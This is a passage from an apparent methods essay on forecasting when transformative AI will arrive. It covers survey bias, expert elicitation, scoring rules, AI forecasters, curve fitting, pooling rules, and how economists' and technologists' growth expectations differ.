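LEAP overrepresents people with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that directs money and careers towards doing the most good and has long taken an interest in the dangers of AI. They made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, on a deliberately broad definition that counts anyone who works on AI safety. They probably expect transformative AI sooner than the other respondents do, so their overrepresentation pushes the forecasts earlier, while the shortage of company staff pushes them later.

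Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both by giving company respondents more weight and Effective Altruists less, until the panel resembled the list of invitees. The main results barely changed, which is consistent with the formula. Even if Effective Altruists put the chance of AGI by some year 20 percentage points higher than everyone else, a 14-point surplus of them would raise the average by less than three points.

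Weighting can correct only for recorded traits, though. An eminent professor who thinks forecasting AGI is a waste of time will probably decline to take twelve surveys a year about it, and giving more weight to professors of the same age and citation count won't make up for that missing opinion. Such people would presumably give late dates or say "never". Some who enrol also lose interest, and 23% fewer experts completed LEAP's second survey than its first.

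About 35% of the economists who responded to the third study came from the group that studies AI, compared with roughly 22% of those invited. Only two of the 69 respondents came from the group of famous economists. Respondents were also younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted for experience and continent, which left AI specialists overrepresented. This could make the forecast dates earlier or later, because economists who study AI may have chosen the subject believing that AI will change everything, but they will also have read a lot about how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies.

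### Borrowing from the practice of expert judgement

Engineers and risk analysts have long had to make numerical estimates about events with little data, such as dam failures, and they developed procedures for getting better answers from experts. The best known is the Delphi method, which began at the RAND Corporation. Experts answer anonymously, a facilitator shows everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity lets junior researchers disagree with famous ones, who can also change their answers without embarrassment. But experts may agree in the last round only because they are tired of being in the minority.

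*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study that 15 of 32 invited experts joined and 12 finished. The panel ranked research questions about forecasting AI and wasn't asked for dates. The XPT came closer to a Delphi on AI itself because it included debates. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters on the danger from AI. LEAP works like a very slow Delphi, since panellists can read the published results before they answer a question again. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in its eighth survey, about ten months after originally asking it, so panellists could have changed their minds as much because of the news as because of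 other panellists' reasons.

Organisers can also train experts before asking the real questions. The training teaches them to start from how often similar things have happened, to express doubt as a range, and to check whether events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In the geopolitical tournaments that identified the superforecasters, about an hour of this training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. ESPAI's organisers tested the wording by having researchers think aloud as they answered, which improves the questions but doesn't train the respondents. LEAP has no formal course, but its background notes and past figures encourage experts to start from past frequencies. A short course would be easy to try on AI timing, but its benefit is uncertain because nobody knows which past events resemble transformative AI.

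The mathematician Roger Cooke weighted experts by their performance. In his method, the analyst mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 test questions, the truth should fall outside the expert's range about twice.

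Suppose the true answer falls outside one expert's 90% ranges three times and another's 12 times. Cooke's method calculates how probable a mismatch at least that bad would be if each expert's ranges were accurate 90% ranges. If the misses and hits are spread fairly evenly on both sides, the first expert scores about 0.8 and the second about one in a million. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving very wide ranges, and uses the resulting weights to combine their answers to the real questions. The second expert would have almost no influence, regardless of how many citations they had.

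None of the three surveys weights its experts this way. LEAP could, because some of its questions settle within months, and Murphy and colleagues intend to study how short-term accuracy relates to long-run forecasts. But the skill may not carry over. An expert who can predict an AI's score on a test next spring may know no more than anyone else about 2050, and 20 good answers during a few years of steady progress are weak evidence of good judgement in a boom or a collapse.

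### Paying for honesty about distant events

When an outcome will be known soon, an organiser can reward honesty with a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Take someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and states a probability r. The penalty they should expect is

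0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r².

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest when they report 30%, at 0.21. Reporting 50% to sound bold raises it to 0.25. Experiments have found that people forecast more accurately when they are paid according to such scores than when they are not.

A payment in 2050 gives forecasters little incentive today. At 5% interest, $100 paid then is worth about $31 now, and the payer may no longer exist. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI would make everyone rich, or kill everyone, also has little reason to care about winning a prize in that world.

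Reciprocal scoring lets organisers reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser splits forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to be capable and trying to work out the truth, your best guess at their answer is your own best guess at the truth. Ezra Karger and three co-authors tested this in 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked, and found that it improved accuracy about as much as ordinary scoring did. The XPT used it for long-range questions, including those about AI.

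Paying forecasters to match another group's forecast can lead them to hide what only they know. An engineer at an AI company who has seen unreleased systems might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, but if they expect the other group to say 15%, they earn most by writing 15%. Publicity can have a similar effect on everyone else. Once newspapers have widely reported 2050, it becomes the obvious guess at what others will say, and a panel could keep giving that date after most members had privately changed their minds.

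The other solution is to let a later panel decide, as LEAP does for its 2030 scenarios and for AGI. Forecasters are then predicting a vote rather than an event, and that difference has already caused one dispute. Panellists who stay on will also be voting on questions that decide their own prizes, although one vote among hundreds can't change much. A bigger concern is who will vote. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years from June 2025, but its AGI question runs to 2100, so someone would have to recruit a new panel. People who have grown up with very capable AI may set a higher bar for "AGI" than today's experts have in mind, which gives forecasters a further reason to predict a later date.

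The best way to spend money on forecasts of arrival dates is probably to pay respondents well for their time and thought and to score their answers to near-term questions. Only their conscience and their written reasons keep their answers about 2050 honest.

### AI systems as respondents

An organiser can now also put the questions to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about real events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) announced in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. For the best one, made by Cassi AI, the institute calculated that a gap like the one it observed would arise by luck about 41% of the time if the two were really equal. The test therefore failed to find a difference, but it didn't show that there is none. The human forecasts also date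 from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute says becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment supplies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Better evidence came in September from the Metaculus Cup, where humans and machines answered the same questions at the same time. AI systems finished first, second and fifth against hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who excludes AI systems now misses some of the best available respondents for questions about the next few months.

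An arrival date is a very different kind of question from those in ForecastBench. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. On the questions taken from prediction markets, the systems can also see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 human and machine forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price they were given. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying near a good price, but no comparable price exists for 2050. It can find the published surveys, so its answer may partly repeat the experts the organiser has already asked.

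AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, which make up much of what economists are asked about AI. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to quite grasp the idea. Staff expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters. They are building a new test with a clone of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what would have happened.

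Nobody has yet published a convincing test of AI systems on long-range questions. Scientists don't want to wait decades for a result, and the one study of 25-year forecasts that Alexander mentions covers only humans. Asking today's model to "predict" 2015 from 2000 doesn't work well, because its training data covers what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of these tests, treats claims of parity based on old questions as doubtful for the same reason. The ideal test would take a model trained only on text from before some distant date and ask it to forecast the decades that followed.

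Forecasters seem to have particular trouble predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, and AI solved one in September. One miss at 5% proves little, but he says forecasters underestimate AI progress like this every year. The likely cause is that they start from the historical rate and adjust slightly, which works well in other areas.

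A forecast about colds shows how that habit can affect long-range predictions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes of research, it gave a 7% chance and called the target extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". The answer depends heavily on whether AI will have transformed medicine by 2040, but the system's explanation left that possibility aside.

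A hundred runs of one AI system don't produce a hundred independent opinions, and systems from different companies learn from much the same text. Averaging their forecasts with the experts' could swamp the panel with what is nearly a single view. Bright Line Watch, which surveys experts on American politics, follows a better practice in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It publishes the forecasts and reasoning of three AI systems beside the experts' figures, so readers can see where the machines differ and why.

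## Turning many answers into one distribution

To combine ESPAI answers into one distribution, an analyst fits a curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability, then pools the curves. The choice of pooling rule matters far more than the choice of curve.

### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, which puts the chance that the event happens within x years at

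F(x) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(x/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du.

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. θ stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis, and k sets its shape. When k is a whole number, the formula describes the time needed to clear k hurdles one after another, if each takes θ years on average and could be cleared at any moment. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail to the right, which suits an arrival date. Its total probability is always 100%, so it can't assign any chance to transformative AI never arriving. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of people at three AI conferences, copied the method.

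With only k and θ to adjust, an analyst can make the curve pass through any two of a person's points, but usually not all three. Sometimes the curve still comes close to all three. The median answers to the fixed-probability question on HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives about 5, 20 and 53. But someone who expects HLMI soon and sees a one-in-ten chance that the field stalls for more than a century might answer 10, 20 and 150 years. A gamma curve through the first two answers passes 99.9999% long before year 150, when the person put the chance at only 90%.

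The method AI Impacts uses to choose k and θ makes this worse. It minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and those on the curve. Since no probability exceeds 100%, overshooting a 90% answer adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum, while missing the 50% answer can add up to 0.25. As one would expect, Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers, found that when the gamma curve cannot fit all three answers, it often matches two exactly and misses the third completely, and the third is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gives 99.98%. By his informal count, more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

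He prefers to minimise the log loss, which for a person's probability p and the curve's probability q is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

added up over the three points. Under squared error, a curve that says 55% where the person said 50% is exactly as bad as one that says 95% where the person said 90%. Under log loss the second miss costs about four times as much, which is reasonable, because it halves the chance that the person gave to a late arrival. And if the curve gets close to 100% where the person said 90%, the log loss grows without limit.

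Adamczewski removed the problem at the three points by developing a more flexible family of interpolating curves that pass smoothly through every point a respondent gives. The method is proprietary, though he has published the fitted curves so that others can check his results. Below 10% and above 90%, the curves are still a guess about what the person believes.

Switching to log loss, to the exact curves, or to two other standard families hardly changed the pooled result. Most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with, but Adamczewski admits that he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones make so little difference. The gamma curve is fairly safe for an analyst who wants only the middle of the group's distribution, but anyone who publishes individual curves or cares about the tails should use curves that match what people said.

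### Three ways to pool

Each of n people gives a probability, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, that transformative AI will arrive by a certain year. An analyst can pool these probabilities in three common ways, repeating the calculation for every year to get a full curve.

- Mean of probabilities: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- Median: the middle value, once the answers are in order.
- Geometric mean of odds: turn each answer into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiply the n odds together and take the nth root to get O. The pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

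Grace and colleagues use the mean, and Adamczewski uses the median. The geometric mean of odds is popular among forecasters who pool a few careful predictions. These methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0%, 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 1%, 10%, 20% | 10.3% | 10% | 6.1% |
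| 0.1%, 10%, 20% | 10.0% | 10% | 2.9% |

The odds in the first row are 1/99 and 1/9. Their geometric mean is the square root of 1/891, about 0.0335, which converts to a probability of 0.0335 / 1.0335, or 3.2%. When the sceptical expert moves from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. With three experts, the median does not change.

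Whether the pooled forecast should respond when one expert moves from 1% to 0.1% depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the two is right and you have no idea which, the chance of the event is half of 1% plus half of 10%, which is the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same pair of experts and argues for averaging their probabilities. If instead each expert knows something the other doesn't, a confident answer is a sign of strong evidence, and a rule that ignores the difference between 1% and 0.1% discards that evidence.

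Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether you update on new evidence before or after pooling, as long as the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and both think a piece of news is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Updating multiplies each expert's odds by ten, which raises 1% to 9.2% and 10% to 52.6%. Pooling these new forecasts gives 25%, and so does pooling the original forecasts and then updating. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 31% if you update first and 37% if you pool first.

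Tests on questions with known answers slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the rules on 69 geopolitical questions forecast by about 1,300 people, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. On 847 settled questions from Metaculus, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than any change of rule, and lowered the mean's score to 0.122. These were yes-or-no questions that settled while people were still following them, so they are weak evidence about which rule works best for a probability curve that runs to 2100.

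Satopää and colleagues got still better scores by "extremising", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. The reasoning is that if several people have separate grounds for saying 70%, the group as a whole has grounds for saying more. The adjustment is drastic (a power of 2.5 turns a pooled 20% into 3%), and it did not help on the Metaculus questions. AI researchers have mostly read the same papers and seen the same products, so there is little case for extremising their forecasts.

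With a large survey, the geometric mean of odds fails for a more basic reason. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, however high the other answers are, or undefined if one of them is 100%. At least 15% of the people who got the fixed-year question on FAOL gave it a 0% chance of happening within 50 years. For nearly every year, many of the fitted ESPAI curves are also so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1.

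One repair is to cap the extremes, for example by counting answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%, but the result then depends heavily on the cap chosen. Adamczewski used caps to show how much the mean ignores. On the ESPAI answers, the mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. That is a severe cap for a survey that asked people for their 10% and 90% dates. The geometric mean of odds can work on a small collection of published forecasts. Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each of a set of published AI timelines, combined the curves this way, and got results close to those of another method.

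An analyst could also pool years instead of probabilities, by combining the years by which each person gives a 50% chance of transformative AI. The mean doesn't work here because a few enormous answers dominate it. The median avoids this problem and gives the same curve as the median of probabilities. For example, if half the group gives at least a 50% chance by 2060, the median probability for 2060 is 50%. Adamczewski chose the median because the two methods agree.

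When a question asks for probabilities across several outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people split their probability between "by 2035", "2036 to 2060" and "later or never" as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the three add up to 90%. Murphy and colleagues report averages for LEAP's scenario questions to avoid this problem.

### What moved in the reanalysis of ESPAI

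Adamczewski's other change was to combine the answers about HLMI and FAOL, which he regarded as two wordings of one question. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

| Curve | Pooling rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, by the published method | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, by the published method | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
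| HLMI and FAOL combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For FAOL, Grace and colleagues give 2116 as the even-odds year; 2110 is the figure in Adamczewski's comparison.)

In 2100, the FAOL respondents fall into two camps, one giving a probability near zero and the other near 100%. Several centuries later, most consider full automation nearly certain, but a sizeable minority still doesn't, which keeps the mean below 80% until 2843. The median doesn't depend on how low this minority's probabilities are. In the early years, a few people give high probabilities and most give almost none, so the mean is well above the median. A median curve therefore starts lower, finishes higher and looks more confident than a mean curve made from the same answers.

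The table changes both the event and the pooling rule, but a rough calculation separates their effects. In 2110 the published curves give 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, so an equal mix under the mean would give 65%, while Adamczewski's median curve has already passed 80%. In 2047 the published curves give 50% and a little under 20%, which would average to about a third, while the median curve doesn't reach 20% until 2048. The mean and median nearly agree around the middle of the distribution, and Adamczewski notes that when he treats HLMI and FAOL separately, his curves reach 50% in very similar years to the published ones. So the move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including FAOL, and the thinner tails come from using the median.

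Adamczewski has high confidence in using the exact curves, which changed almost nothing, and moderate confidence in combining the two events, which changed a lot. Using the median instead of the mean also changed a lot, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low". Depending on the method, the same responses give someone preparing for the late 2040s odds of one in three or one in five, and no fact about AI can settle which method to use.

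For planning, the mean is safer because it keeps the early probability that a minority of respondents assign, and a planner usually can't tell whether that minority is wrong. The median better describes the typical respondent. Combining the HLMI and FAOL answers is harder to defend. If the two wordings describe one event, the blend averages out differences caused by the wording, but if respondents had different events in mind, it doesn't forecast either one. A milder version of this objection applies to Grace and colleagues, who give equal weight to the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers when they combine them.

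AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds of ESPAI. Readers should check that the same rule produced the curves from two rounds before they interpret a shift between them as a change in opinion.

### Working through a conditional answer

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for LEAP's AGI forecast in two parts, which have to be combined. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 50% of 80%, or 40%.

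The all-in chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so linear interpolation puts the date halfway between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057. A gamma curve fitted to the three quartiles gives the same year. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their all-in chance by 2047 is 40%. The gap between the conditional and all-in medians depends heavily on the chance given to AGI this century. If the panel had put that chance at 50%, the all-in median would have been 2100, and below 50% there would be no median this century.

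The choice of curve hardly matters for 2057, which lies between two answers that panellists gave, but it matters a good deal for 2030, which lies outside the range of their answers. The gamma curve implies an all-in chance of about 3.5% by 2030, and a straight line from zero in 2026 implies about 6%. Murphy and colleagues likewise warn that LEAP's fitted curves rest on extrapolation below each person's 25th percentile and above the 75th. A "chance of AGI by 2030" taken from such a curve is therefore the analyst's extrapolation rather than an answer from the panel.

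The 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate lists, so multiplying them can also give a badly wrong result, as it does for these three invented panellists.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | All in, by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three all-in forecasts is 20%. The two calculations would agree exactly if both columns ranked the panellists in the same order, with those surest that AGI will come also expecting it soonest. This is probably roughly true of LEAP's experts, but the published medians can't confirm it. The institute could check by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

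### Disagreement and uncertainty

Averaging a panel's forecasts gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2045 if every member says 50%, but also if half are certain it will arrive by then and half are certain it won't. In the divided panel, one half is badly wrong, and a reader can learn a lot by finding out why the two halves disagree. The unanimous panel has no such disagreement to investigate, and adding more opinions of the same kind won't help.

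Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's means.

Suppose three people's forecasts for the arrival year have means of 2040, 2050 and 2060, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years, or a variance of 100. The variance of the three means is (10² + 0² + 10²) / 3, or about 67. The total variance is about 167, so uncertainty within each person's forecast accounts for 60% of it and disagreement between them for 40%.

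Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in pooled forecasts comes from each person's uncertainty and how much from disagreement between people. Across all the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that let people express a range, 49% came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from about 7% to 35%. The middle half of the experts' best guesses, which measures disagreement, runs from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's range, which measures individual uncertainty, runs from 9% to 28%, using the median of the low figures and the median of the high ones. The three ranges are similar in width, and anyone who publishes only one should say which it is.

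Variance works well for percentages, which can't go above 100. For arrival dates, a single answer of the year 5000 can dominate the variance, so an analyst should compare the spread of the middle half of the answers instead.

Pooling also has a drawback, which the split makes visible. If each forecaster's ranges are accurate, the average of their distributions is too wide, because it adds their disagreement to uncertainty each has already counted. The pooled distribution therefore represents the panel's full range of beliefs well, but Murphy and colleagues caution that it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast.

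The pooled spread can change even when nobody changes their mind. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation surveys, points out that the spread moves whenever a forecaster with unusual or very uncertain views joins or drops out. LEAP's panel also shrinks and grows. When the institute compared its first and eighth surveys on AI's impact, it used only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both. The same precaution is right for comparing forecasts of arrival dates.

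Many published charts make the two kinds of spread hard to see. The shaded band around the ESPAI curve in Grace and colleagues' paper is a 95% confidence interval for the average, which shows how much the average might have differed if AI Impacts had reached different researchers. Quadrupling the number of respondents would roughly halve the width of the band even if their opinions stayed just as scattered. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as growing agreement. Adamczewski estimates that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

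His alternative is to plot the pooled curve and shade the middle half of individual answers for each year. On the combined HLMI and FAOL curve, the line is at 20% in 2048, with shading from 1% to 60%, and at 80% in 2103, with shading from 25% to 100%. The height of the shading shows how much people disagree, but some of it reflects which wording of the question each person got, so separate charts for each wording are also useful.

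A second chart can show how uncertain each respondent is. It has horizontal bars for about 50 randomly chosen respondents, sorted by median. Each bar runs from the year the respondent reaches 25% probability to the year they reach 75%, with a dot at their median. Long bars mean that individuals are unsure, and widely scattered dots mean that they disagree with each other. Bars that run off the right-hand edge should end in an arrow, and people who never reach 50% should get a row of their own rather than being left out.

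## How technologists and economists differ, and why

Two forecasters can put transformative AI decades apart because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve or, even if they agree on that, about how much it will change the economy. A pooled forecast curve mixes these disagreements. Karger and colleagues designed their survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, to separate them. Participants gave a probability for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, then forecast the US economy under each one.

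The slow and rapid scenarios resemble LEAP's. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days.

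### Similar forecasts of AI, different forecasts of growth

The first two columns of figures are group averages, which Karger and colleagues also report in a summary of the study. The last column shows how much members of each group disagreed about the rapid scenario.

| Group | Slow | Moderate or rapid | Rapid (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% | 61% | 7–20% |
| 52 AI specialists | 38% | 62% | 5–20% |
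| 38 superforecasters | 45% | 55% | 5–15% |
| 401 members of the public | 41% | 59% | 5–25% |

On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave them 42% and 13%, and the public gave them 41% and 18%. Every group, including the AI specialists, thought the rapid scenario was the least likely. Economists disagreed with each other far more than they disagreed with AI specialists. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

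The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If rapid, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% annual growth for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. If growth were 3.5% in the late 2040s, the economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than under the overall forecast. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expect something like the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973, when the United States grew by about 4% a year.

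No group's median forecast comes near the 15% growth that some forecasters use to define transformative AI. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7%, and the median AI specialist gave a 10% chance that it would exceed 9.3%. An economist and a technologist who expect AGI in the same year could therefore give very different dates for transformative AI, and the economist might not expect it to arrive at all.

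### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist, collected forecasts of how much AI will add to growth between 2025 and 2035. He concluded in 2025 that forecasters mostly differ about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human work. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

The variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 can be split into four parts. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 79%, and their uncertainty about which scenario would happen accounted for 5%. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.3%. So about 98% of the disagreement was about the effects of AI. The pattern was similar for other outcomes,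 including employment and inequality.

Disagreement about the pace of AI explains little of the spread in economists' growth forecasts because most of these economists don't think the pace matters much for growth. If one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, but both think rapid progress would raise growth by about one percentage point, their overall forecasts differ by only about 0.13 percentage points. Economists disagree more about growth within each scenario. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their forecasts for 2025–29 ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

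The median economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, which would rise to only 3.3% if the economist became certain of rapid AI progress. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10–15%. Convincing the typical economist that AI will progress rapidly would therefore close only about a tenth of the gap with Amodei. Ben Moll and Alex Imas, both economists, think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

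LEAP provides some support for this reading. Karger and colleagues found that the panel's members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities in February 2026 than the participants in their own study had, but forecast much the same economic outcomes. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups of experts in LEAP's first surveys, which included many questions about what AI will do by a given year, and found no systematic difference between them. Fewer than one in ten comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one in twenty. If the groups are this similar, combining their forecasts into a single "expert" figure loses little information.

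Cunningham's reading fits published estimates better. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, largely because most of the tasks AI affects are low in value or beyond what it can do reliably. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, leading to explosive growth. Karger and colleagues accept that these views are partly compatible, since both sides agree on the economic theory but apply it to very different AI.

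The survey's design may also hide some disagreement about capability. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it covers both an economist who expects AI only to meet the description and an engineer who expects AI to keep improving itself far beyond human ability. If they forecast 3% and 15% growth, the decomposition counts the difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect is small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the industry, where only 27 of the 52 AI specialists worked, and that the survey's charts of past growth may have drawn people towards historical rates.

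The decomposition is therefore good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with the people who run AI companies. Moll and Imas show that these two groups could agree about capabilities and still disagree about growth, but it is still unclear what each side means by "rapid progress".

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's researchers have surveyed a much larger group of technologists. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 of the company's staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). They compared the staff with the public rather than with economists, and the staff came from every department, so not all of them build AI systems.

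The two groups had similar views of present AI but different expectations of future AI. About a quarter of each thought that current systems could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
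| AI will be able to carry out such a study by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

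Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff. Leaving "never" out of a combined distribution would therefore exclude a large share of the public's answers and almost none of the staff's.

Familiarity with AI explains some of the gap. Of the Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to master at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of Americans who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic staff. Americans in computing, engineering and science thought AI would be able to do 33% of their work, and the regular users among them thought 40%, still far below the staff's 75%. Anthropic staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models, according to *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Financial interest and self-selection may also push their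 answers towards fast progress, as with company staff in other surveys.

The researchers then put each person's answers into an economic model to see how fast the economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median result was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 7,613 other adults in September, and their median was 5.6%, so the public result seems stable.

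The calculation seems to support Cunningham, because different beliefs about AI lead to enormous differences in growth. But it can't show disagreement about economics, since the researchers used the same economic model for everyone. Nobody in the survey forecast 17% growth. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median for 2025–29 was 2.4%. The samples and years differ, but the model probably accounts for much of the gap between 2.4% and 5.4%, because few people work out the economic consequences of their beliefs about AI.

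The two groups seem to agree on how automation affects unemployment. Sacher and colleagues report that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that the strength of the link was very similar. Most staff expected US unemployment to be above 12% in 2030, compared with about 4% at the time of the survey. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress, so this outcome also depends on more than how good the AI is.

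### Why economists expect slower change

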